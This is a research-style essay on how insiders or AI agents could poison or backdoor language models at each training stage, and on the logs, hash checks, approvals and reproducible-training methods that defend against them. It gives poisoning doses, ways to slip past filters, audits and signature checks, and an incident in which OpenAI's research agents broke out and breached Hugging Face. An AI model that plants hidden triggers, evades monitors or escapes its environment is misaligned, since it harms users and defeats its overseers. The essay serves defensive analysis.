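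OpenAI has since isolated its research systems more strictly and now requires monitors that read models' reasoning during all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluation of its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging for catching rogue agents, but these monitors would not detect an employee editing a dataset by hand.

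The incident is an uncertain guide to how an employee would fare. The agents found security flaws that were previously unknown, something most employees couldn't do, but they also generated enough traffic to crash a server. An employee might already have the necessary access and need to make only one change. OpenAI could easily take longer to notice that change than it took to notice the agents.

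### How long discovery took

The table lists the first sign of trouble separately from when the company identified who or what was responsible. ByteDance's allegations are disputed, and the recording case has not been proved.

| Incident | Start | First sign | Company identified who or what was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance training sabotage | June 2024 | Unstable training; date not public | By August, one to three months after the start |
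| xAI prompt change | May 14, 2025 | Strange public replies the same day | Prompt change identified by the next day; no person named publicly |
| Alleged OpenAI recording | About September 28, 2026 | Device found on September 30 | Employee arrested on October 9 |
| OpenAI's models | May 12, 2026 | Messages and internet access seen in late May | July 19 to 20, almost ten weeks after the start |

The two quickest discoveries were a chatbot bringing up the same political claim everywhere and a recorder behind a television, both of which almost anyone would recognize as wrong. In the slower cases, the early signs could pass for ordinary technical trouble. Training runs become unstable and servers crash for many innocent reasons, so a company can notice a problem weeks before it suspects that someone caused it.

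Each incident had some effect that a person or a monitoring tool could notice without knowing what to look for. A dormant backdoor would have no such effect until its trigger appeared. Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations a day, the trigger occurs in one in a million of them, and one affected user in a thousand reports the result. The first report would arrive after 100 days on average. If only the attacker ever used the trigger, the backdoor could go unreported for as long as the model stayed in service.

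The times in the table are also biased toward quick discoveries, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed. The average time is roughly a month, but one more case that stayed hidden for two years would raise it to almost six months.

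## Records and shared approval as controls on insiders

Tamper-proof records could have made it easier to trace the cause of the unstable training at ByteDance and the agents' actions at OpenAI. Requiring a second person to approve each change would also make it harder for an employee to act alone.

### Three levels of security

Davidson's research note for Forethought distinguishes three levels of protection. Under Plan C, the lowest, a company audits the finished model by testing its behavior and examining its internal workings. Plan B adds reliable protection against anyone replacing a widely deployed model's weights or system prompt. Plan A also adds a tamper-proof record of all training data, which the company can use to filter out poisoned data before training or to guide its audits afterward.

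The table applies the three levels to the stages of training. Davidson doesn't apply them by stage, so most of the entries are inferences.

| Where the insider acts | Plan C: audits only | Plan B: audits and no swaps | Plan A: audits, no swaps and recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training data | Can add unrecorded text | Same | Needs recorded text that passes the filters |
| SFT and preference data | Can add or alter examples without a record | Same | Needs recorded examples that look harmless |
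| Reinforcement learning | Can change tasks, graders or reward code | Same | Can still change graders and reward code if the record covers only data |
| Checkpoint before the audit | Can edit the weights if the audit misses the change | Same | Same, unless the laboratory also signs checkpoints between stages |
| Model after the audit | Can swap the weights or prompt | Blocked | Blocked |

Under Plan B, an implant has to get through the audit. This is easier if the implant has a fixed trigger, because the auditors would have to guess the trigger. Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end and recommends it only while companies build the records for Plan A.

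Even Plan A leaves some openings. Davidson suggests that an employee with access to a partly trained model might use it to create innocent-looking data that teaches a hidden behavior. An employee might also keep testing poisoned data against the filter until some of it passes. The proposed responses are to vet data generated during training with extra care and to restrict who knows how the filter works.

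Davidson "suspects" that frontier companies are at Plan C, but gives no evidence or detailed reasons. The public record is consistent with this, since no laboratory appears to have shown that its servers block unapproved models or that it keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Davidson wrote in January 2026, and companies may have improved since then without announcing it.

Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will reach Plan A before data poisoning becomes catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. But a record started late can't show what happened to older data, so a laboratory that reuses an old corpus would still have to trust whoever handled it before the record began.

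### The main controls and what they cost

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets on write-once storage, which lets software read a file but never change it. They also want laboratories to keep copies in several places and hash them again at intervals. Hashing takes little computing time. At four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pretraining mix takes up about 24 terabytes, which one machine reading a gigabyte a second could hash in under seven hours. The larger drawback is inconvenience. To remove somebody's private data, for example, a laboratory would have to create and approve a new version of the corpus, and then find a way to destroy the old one.

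A transformation log lists every filter, edit and merge that staff apply to the data. Banerjee and Aarne also want a record of each document's origin, such as the web address and date of a crawled page. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, similarly recommends a provenance database with cryptographic signatures. Engineers have to do all their work through tools that keep these records, because a correction by hand would leave a gap. The log also has to be on a system those engineers can't edit.

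Requiring two people to approve a change means that an insider needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to datasets and filters, and it makes just as much sense for graders and reward code, where one edit can affect millions of answers. If a laboratory makes 200 such changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, the reviews take 50 hours, or the full working day of about six people. Reviewers with that much to check may approve changes without reading them.

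Laboratories can also divide the work on filters. One team might handle spam and another hidden messages, so that most employees don't know how to get a document through the whole pipeline. A laboratory can check that nobody has weakened a filter by planting known malicious samples that the filter should catch. If a filter normally catches 95% of them, it should miss about five out of 100. If someone weakens it so that it catches only 80%, it will miss about 20, which is far too many to be chance.

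This test works less well if an employee adds an exception for one narrow kind of text, because the result won't change unless the samples include that kind. The people running the test also have to hide the samples from the filter's developers and remove any that get through, since these could poison the laboratory's own model.

Signing a checkpoint takes minutes, so most of the effort goes into protecting the signing key. For releases, Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorize deployment and an independent check that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it was supposed to behave. Approval is more useful if it comes from people outside the team that trained the model, but they will need time to understand what they are signing, and a delay just before a launch can be expensive.

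### One altered file

Suppose a laboratory filters a corpus of 3.87 billion documents, divides it into 10,000 files, hashes each one and keeps the list of hashes on a separate system. A month later, an employee adds 250 poisoned documents to one of the files. At the next check, only that file's hash fails to match the list.

The mismatch shows which file changed and that it changed after the last successful check, but not who changed it or why, since a failing disk would also produce a different hash. If the laboratory has a second copy, comparing the two files will quickly reveal the added documents. Without one, staff would have to search about 387,000 documents. Hashing every document separately would avoid that search, and at 32 bytes per hash the full list would take only 124 gigabytes.

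If the 250 documents entered the file before the laboratory hashed it, every later hash check will pass. A signature check would likewise pass for a model that already contained a backdoor when it was signed. A matching hash also doesn't show that the model trained on that file, unless the loading program checks each hash as it reads the data.

A provenance record can narrow the search for poison that was in the data from the start. Suppose a released model runs a strange command that the previous model never ran. The record might show that 400 million documents are new since the previous corpus, that 5 million of those came from the laboratory's own generation programs, and that 20,000 of those came from a program whose template somebody edited shortly before training. At one document a minute, one person could read those 20,000 in about eight working weeks, or a team of eight could read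 them in about one.

The unusual edit would only give investigators a place to start, since the poison might be somewhere else. Banerjee and Aarne consider it easier to find the data behind a known behavior than to filter out every possible attack, but they still list finding that data as an open problem. An employee could also falsify the record, for example by labelling their own text as a crawled page. Staff could check that label against an independent archive like Common Crawl. If the page did come from the web, the record would give its address but probably not its author.

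### Why a training run is hard to verify

A laboratory can check a finished corpus against a fixed hash because the corpus should never change. The weights change at every update, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a run in progress has no stable hash to check against. Hashing the weights after each update doesn't solve the problem, because honest and dishonest updates both produce a new hash. To tell them apart, someone has to repeat the update from the same starting point and compare the results.

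Banerjee and Aarne list what a full record of each update might contain, including the weights before and after, the data, the random seeds and the internal state of the training algorithm. They expect storing these records to be a major problem. For a model with 32 billion weights, saving the weights alone after each of 100,000 updates would take 6.4 petabytes. A laboratory could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the updates in between, but an exact check requires the recomputation to give the same numbers as the original calculation.

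Repeating a training run often doesn't give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine their results in a different order each time. Different types of hardware can also use different instructions and random number generators.

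These differences accumulate over a long run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that effects this small can make two runs with the same configuration produce meaningfully different models, and *Hawkeye* (2026) makes a similar point about running the same calculation on different hardware. An investigator who repeats a run and gets different weights therefore can't immediately tell whether tampering or rounding caused the difference.

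### Progress on repeatable training

It is easier to repeat a calculation exactly on the same type of hardware than to get identical results on any hardware. A laboratory checking its own staff can usually reuse the same type of machine, so it may not need results that are identical on any hardware.

Repeatable calculation has become much more practical in 2026. *DASH* (2026) reports that the repeatable mode of one widely used program for attention, a central calculation in language models, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's improved scheduling makes part of that calculation up to 1.28 times faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable calculations from pretraining to everyday use "with minimal performance overhead". In one calculation, each processing unit adds up its own share, and the software then combines the subtotals in a fixed order. DeepSeek built the system for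 debugging, stability and consistent post-training, but repeatability would also help investigators check for tampering.

ByteDance now has a tool that might have helped with its unstable training runs in 2024. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes how the tool records short fingerprints of the calculations in two runs and finds the first point where they differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than twenty problems in its training systems, cutting debugging time from days to minutes. The tool could help locate altered training code if the company had a clean run for comparison, but it would not reveal poisoned data used in both runs.

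In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made a whole pretraining run repeatable on different kinds of hardware. The team, from the company Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 updates on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. Replaying them all on one such machine would be impractical, so the team wants many volunteers to check different updates. The original run restarted several times, and the team used hashes to confirm that the repeated updates matched the earlier ones.

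This exactness made training about five times slower than with optimized standard software on the same number of machines. Hashing the model's state added about six seconds per update, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of that delay. A laboratory that needs to repeat runs only on its own hardware would probably see a much smaller slowdown. The published audit covers only pretraining, so it wouldn't detect undeclared data in a later fine-tuning stage.

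Researchers disagree about how practical exact repetition is. *OVIG* (2026) considers it difficult in optimized training systems and accepts small differences between the original and repeated calculations. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem. DeepSeek's system supports the more optimistic view, at least for companies that write their own low-level software. Exact repetition is better for security because any tolerance leaves some room for a deliberate change.

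Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates much of its own training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the throughput lost to making answers exactly repeatable from about 61.5% to 34.35%. They also worked with another project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. Investigators could then check whether the stored tasks and reward code produced a run's updates.

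### Checking a sample of updates

Replaying a whole run takes at least as much compute as the original, so several methods check only some of the updates. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for recording every update in a signed log that people can add to but not edit. The log contains hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights. The system also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to confirm that the declared data and training program produced them.

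In tests on a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system detected undeclared data almost every time at doses similar to those in published poisoning experiments, but the tests spread that data evenly through the run. The chance of replaying at least one update that contains undeclared data is over 99% if there are 500 such updates, but 30% if there are only 35.

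A 1% sample could therefore miss the small doses that are enough to plant a simple backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. Replaying a much larger share of the shorter stages would solve this. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their largest agent in 9.5 hours, so any laboratory that could train the model could afford to repeat the entire stage.

Liu and Sharma's practical system also depends on a disguised checking program that they assume the trainer can't forge or alter. An employee who maintains the training software might be unusually well placed to attack that program. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead has protected hardware recompute a random sample of updates and issue a certificate. *OVIG* warns that such hardware has its own weaknesses, including exposure to attacks through the machine that hosts it.

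Zero-knowledge proofs avoid some of this reliance on hardware. They let a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the underlying data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some of these systems prove that every update followed from the declared data and weights. Others prove only that the final checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs that an auditor chooses, and a model with a dormant backdoor could pass that test.

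*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a training run is much harder than proving a single answer because training is long and often involves randomness. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore unlikely to replace logs and replay at frontier laboratories soon. None of these methods would catch poison already in the declared data.

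### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is lost productivity. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures would slow researchers down and that this discourages companies from adopting them. Some of the work would save as much time as it takes, since repeatable runs and good logs also make ordinary bugs easier to find. The side benefits of two-person approval are less obvious, so a laboratory could require it only for changes that affect a production run. Researchers could still run small experiments freely, but nothing from them could enter a released model without approval and a record.

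Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing knowledge of the filters into compartments could make the filters worse and concentrate power among the few people who understand the whole pipeline. Any of those people would be a more dangerous insider than before, and fewer colleagues could notice something wrong. A laboratory can reduce this problem by restricting only the details that help someone evade a filter, such as its exact thresholds and the planted samples, while still letting many employees read the data logs and approval records.

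How much secrecy helps is an empirical question. Davidson wants experiments on whether attackers gain a large advantage from testing against a company's filters and audits. If they do, that could justify restricting access to those filters and audits. Martin and Mercer observe that many established personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them. Without the experiments Davidson wants, broad compartments could impose large burdens for little benefit.

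Executive override is harder to prevent, because the people who can waive a control may be the ones it is meant to stop. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of the risks of concentrated power without accountability. A written rule offers little protection if the chief executive can order staff to make an exception.

One technical remedy is to divide the key that signs releases into five parts and require any three to approve a release. If employees hold three parts, an executive could pressure them into approving a model without any outsider's agreement. Giving employees only two parts would prevent this, but it would let outsiders delay an urgent security fix.

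Outside assessors can provide another check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a company may protect its public product well while leaving its training systems exposed, so assessors need to examine both. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes giving regulators confidential evidence about defenses against insiders, because publishing the details could help an attacker.

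A company could also send an outside organization a hash of its approval log every day. The hash wouldn't reveal any training data, but it would expose an executive who later rewrote the log. It wouldn't expose a change the executive never logged, so the training system would also have to refuse any file without an approved entry.

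## Which stage offers the most leverage

Several researchers have ranked the ways an attacker could tamper with a model, but they disagree on the order. Banerjee rates poisoned pretraining data as one of the least plausible routes, while Hu and colleagues treat it as the main weak point. The researchers considered different implants and attackers, and made different assumptions about how well laboratories protect their systems.

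### The published rankings

Banerjee's October 2025 essay on secret loyalties has the most detailed ranking, which rates each route by plausibility. Banerjee rates poisoning pretraining data low because a loyalty might take enough poisoned text to be noticed, later training might remove it, and a model in pretraining may be too weak to adopt one. Banerjee also gives low ratings to corrupting human feedback and to tampering with reinforcement learning (RL) that uses automatic scoring. The only reason given for the RL rating is that Banerjee isn't sure how the attack would work.

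Fine-tuning a model to misbehave on a trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, is rated medium. Banerjee estimates that training a simple backdoor takes roughly ten million tokens and would cost about $30 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Instilling a loyalty might need at least a hundred times as much data, but a cost of $3,000 or so would be little obstacle. Getting the laboratory to adopt the altered model is harder. Changes to the written principles that AI graders apply are rated high. Only attacks in which automated AI researchers develop the method are rated very high.

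Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned pretraining data and poisoned post-training data the two primary routes, though they don't rate the stages. They think post-training attacks may succeed more often because an employee can study the filters and write data that passes them. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson instead describes swapping a deployed model as probably the easiest route under current controls. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe" and focus on the danger from text on the open web.

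*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, does not rank the stages. It warns that an attacker could split the poisoning between pretraining and post-training so that each part looks harmless on its own. A ranking that considers one stage at a time would not account for this.

### Loyalties and simple triggers

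Banerjee's ratings exclude models that merely drop their refusals when given a password. Davidson's note includes them and distinguishes three kinds of implant: a loyalty that is always active, a loyalty that a password activates, and a password that only removes the model's safeguards. Davidson considers the third the easiest to create and much less worrying than the other two, though possibly harder to defend against.

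In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), Kwon expects that instilling a secret loyalty would also take substantially more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which would make data filtering more useful. A simple backdoor only has to connect a pattern to an output, while a loyal model has to identify its beneficiary, work out what would help that person in unfamiliar situations, and judge when acting would be too risky. But Kwon notes that models sometimes learn broad goals from surprisingly little data.

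The experiments are consistent with Kwon's expectation but don't establish it. About 35 examples can create a simple backdoor during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 conversations for a narrow loyalty. However, nobody has looked for the smallest number needed for such a loyalty.

Banerjee's estimate for pretraining may be too high. Banerjee supposes that a loyalty would need a hundred times as much poison as a simple backdoor and that this would be 0.01% of the data, which a laboratory might easily catch. But a hundred times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments is 25,000 documents, or about 42 million tokens, which would be only 0.0007% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. This lower figure depends on the number of documents mattering more than their share, which researchers have shown only for simple behaviors.

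The low ratings for two other stages look wrong for simple triggers. Guo and colleagues have since shown one way to attack RL with automatic scoring, by adding 200 prompts. For human feedback, Banerjee's objection about labor doesn't apply to an employee who can edit the stored ratings with a script.

The high rating for written principles must also be qualified, because anyone who reads the principles can see a bias written into them. Banerjee also considers hiding the biased instruction in ordinary-looking text, which would work only if someone had already trained the model to decode it. An employee who could do that training, and get the resulting model adopted, would have little need to change the principles.

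### Outsiders and employees

When Hu and colleagues call post-training data safe, they mean safe from people who can only post on the web. They acknowledge that attacks on later stages are effective but note that such attacks require access ordinary web users lack. This is compatible with Banerjee and Aarne's view that post-training attacks need an insider. Pretraining can be the best route for an outsider with no other way in, even if an employee has several better ones.

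Banerjee and Aarne's reason for expecting more success in post-training is less convincing, because knowing the filters helps at any stage that has them. For example, in the fictional 2028 attack that opens their report, foreign operatives steal pretraining engineers' credentials, use them to study the company's filters, and then place poisoned text in public code repositories. Because the text comes from outside, nobody has to edit an internal dataset. Their argument therefore supports protecting the filters more than ranking post-training above pretraining.

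*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) likewise uses two typical cases as illustrations, an employee tampering with post-training data and an extremist poisoning pretraining data. It also gives a reason inside access matters. Attackers succeed only if the model acquires the particular goal they intended, so they need to be confident that the training worked.

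Someone who posts text on the web may wait months for a model that might have been trained on it, and can then test only the finished product. An employee may be able to test checkpoints along the way. But both the tests and the tampering leave records in datasets, logs, weights and the history of code changes, so investigators have far more evidence for identifying an employee than an outsider. The essay cites a study in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it.

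### Assumptions about security

Davidson and Banerjee disagree about swaps because they make different assumptions about how well stored weights are protected. The altered model is easy to make. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes models that behaved normally until they were asked to edit the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and then added a potentially malicious payload in every test. A researcher at the company, working alone, trained each model on a single GPU in between 14 minutes and a few hours.

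The cost of training offers almost no protection against an insider swapping the model's weights, so the insider's leverage depends mainly on whether the laboratory's servers check the weights they load.

Evidence since Davidson's note has made swaps look more dangerous. Davidson wrote in January that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. In May, Lamerton and Roger found that detection remained low even when auditors knew which politician a model favored, and they recommended dataset monitoring as a primary defense. A model swapped in from outside the normal pipeline could evade that defense, because the laboratory may never have seen its training data. Their result covers only narrow loyalties in small open models, so an audit might still catch a broader or clumsier loyalty.

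Banerjee rates a plain-text change to the system prompt as implausible because the attacker would have to keep colleagues from reading it. The xAI case partly supports this. An employee did get such a change into the product, but users noticed its effects the same day. The rating is therefore a better guide to whether such a change would stay hidden than to whether someone could make it.

### How far later training protects a model

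Banerjee lists later training among the things that could defeat a pretraining implant. Hu and colleagues' results weaken that argument where the trigger is simple, since the file-path backdoor in their largest model worked about as often after RL as after SFT. A laboratory can't assume that ordinary post-training will remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

The result doesn't extend to every implant. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviors more complex than a memorized string would last as long, and SFT removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models. Banerjee's low rating for pretraining may still be right for loyalties, but the stronger reasons for it are the uncertain dose and the attacker's lack of control over what the model learns.

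Banerjee's later essay on the same subject concludes that a loyalty is most likely to succeed if someone inserts it at the end of training, when no further training remains to erode it. It adds that companies keep training frontier models after release, so an attacker can't count on a fixed end point.

### The stages compared

The doses in the table come from different models and behaviors, so they give only a rough idea of how the stages compare. The ratings of insider advantage are judgments based on the access each stage requires.

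| Stage | Access needed | Dose in experiments | Later training to survive | Main review | Insider advantage | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Ability to publish on the web, or to edit the corpus | 250 documents for gibberish; about 500,000 for a harmful command | Mid-training and all post-training | Automated filters | Small before filtering, large after it | Strong for gibberish, moderate for harmful commands; untested at frontier scale |
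| Mid-training data | Ability to supply a dataset or edit the programs that generate one | Unknown | All post-training | Trial runs and benchmarks | Moderate to large | Weak |
| SFT data | Ability to contribute or edit examples | About 35 examples for a simple trigger; 600 to 1,200 for a harmful command | Preference training and RL | Quality checks and sampling | Large | Strong for simple triggers, moderate for commands |
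| Preference data | Ability to rate answers or edit stored ratings | About 212 to 2,100 pairs out of 42,500 | RL, if it follows | Checks on raters and labels | Moderate for a rater, large for an employee | Moderate |
| RL tasks | Ability to supply or edit tasks | 200 prompts | Any further RL | Monitoring of training environments | Large | Moderate; few studies |
| Graders and reward code | Ability to edit the scoring system | One change, tested with the trigger in half the prompts | Any further RL | Code review | Very large | Weak for rare triggers |
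| Written principles | Ability to edit the text or the grader's instructions | Five rules for an open bias | Depends on where the laboratory uses them | Many readers | Large | Moderate for open biases; none for hidden loyalties |
| Choice of checkpoint | Influence over the decision | Can't create a specific backdoor | Little or none | Benchmarks and safety tests | Large, but with little leverage | Strong mathematical limit |
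| Stored or deployed weights | Write access to the files or the release system | Fewer than ten neurons, or a complete replacement | None for the current version | Comparison with a trusted copy; signature checks | Very large | Strong that it works; almost none on whether laboratories would notice |

The evidence best supports SFT as the stage with the most leverage for an insider who can add training examples but can't alter the finished weights. Syros and colleagues trained coding agents to run a harmful command with up to 1,200 SFT examples. For a similar behavior, Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 pretraining documents, roughly 400 times as many. The true ratio could be very different, because the 1,200 examples made up a quarter of the SFT dataset and nobody has tested the same number in a much larger one.

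Stored weights offer even more leverage if the laboratory doesn't check them properly, but the evidence on how well laboratories check them is the most limited.

The table covers only the main model, but an insider could also target a laboratory's safety classifiers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 study by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a classifier. The loss of robustness was small enough to escape notice in adversarial testing. An employee who works on a classifier might therefore weaken a control on the main model without access to that model's training data.

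### Executives and automated research

Some researchers worry more about particular people or systems than about any one stage. In the later essay, Banerjee worries most about company leaders and state actors. Leaders can get direct access to training systems and bypass security rules, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. Banerjee and Aarne add that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could put executives under unprecedented temptation or pressure to secretly take control of a model.

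Banerjee also expects automated AI researchers to install loyalties. On this view, a sensible attacker would wait until AI can train its own successors, because a loyal model could then pass on its loyalty without further help. Banerjee thinks installing a loyalty would probably be too hard for one person without substantial help from AI. If so, an executive who now needs an engineer's cooperation might eventually be able to use a capable AI agent instead.

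According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect agents to take over all of AI research and development, including review and final decisions, between 2027 and 2028. They warn that a misaligned agent could poison training data or reward models without any person telling it to. A final audit might not catch a model corrupted this way, since standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. People still make the most consequential decisions, including whether to release a model.

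An executive or an AI agent still has to alter data, rewards or weights, so neither belongs in the table as a separate stage. But either can let one attacker reach more stages with fewer people cooperating. A laboratory with excellent controls on its SFT data would gain little from them if its chief executive could order an exception, or if one employee's agents could edit the data, the reward code and the monitoring system.

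Banerjee argues that a person who wants an agent to install a loyalty has to tell it so, probably in fairly clear language, so a company could concentrate on monitoring what people ask its agents to do. This seems promising against ordinary employees but would work less well against an executive who controls the monitoring. The monitor would also have to distinguish real attacks from legitimate backdoor research, which involves similar requests. If a misaligned agent acted on its own, there might be no such request to find.

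Banerjee's very high rating for automated research is a reasonable forecast for secret loyalties, but no published experiment has tested whether an agent could get one past a laboratory's real controls. The forecast is much less relevant to simple triggers. AISLE's researcher made several triggered models alone, so an attacker who wants one has no technical reason to wait for AI research to be automated.

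### Three employees

Suppose a data engineer, a post-training researcher and a release administrator work at the same laboratory, each with only the access their job requires. Each might want to give the next model a simple but harmful triggered behavior.

The data engineer can edit the pretraining corpus but not the fine-tuning data. Based on Hu and colleagues' figures, a harmful command might require about 500,000 documents, or one in 7,700 in a corpus with as many documents as Olmo 3's. SFT might require far fewer, but the engineer would have to ask for access, which would create a record and might raise questions. Pretraining therefore offers this person the most leverage, though other stages would be better for someone with different permissions. If the laboratory makes the filtered corpus read-only and checks its hashes, the engineer has to get text through the filters as an outsider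 would, but with better knowledge of how they work.

The post-training researcher needs much less data and may also be able to change the scoring code. The main obstacle is that colleagues know who contributed what. If 35 of the researcher's 5,000 examples contain a trigger, a colleague who reads 200 at random has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one, though they might not recognize it. Reading each contribution before it joins the main dataset and requiring a second person to approve changes to the scoring code would reduce this researcher's leverage more than any control on the pretraining corpus.

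The release administrator may never see a training example, but with write access to the approved weights, they could replace the whole model if servers don't check what they load. The swap would bypass both the data filters and all later training. Signature checks on every server would block it and leave the administrator little leverage, provided other people controlled the signing key and the checking software.

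Without signature checks, the administrator probably has the most leverage of the three and the data engineer the least. Reliable checks put the researcher first and the administrator last. The order also depends on keeping the three jobs separate. If the researcher's agents can edit the corpus and approve releases, the researcher has the leverage of all three.
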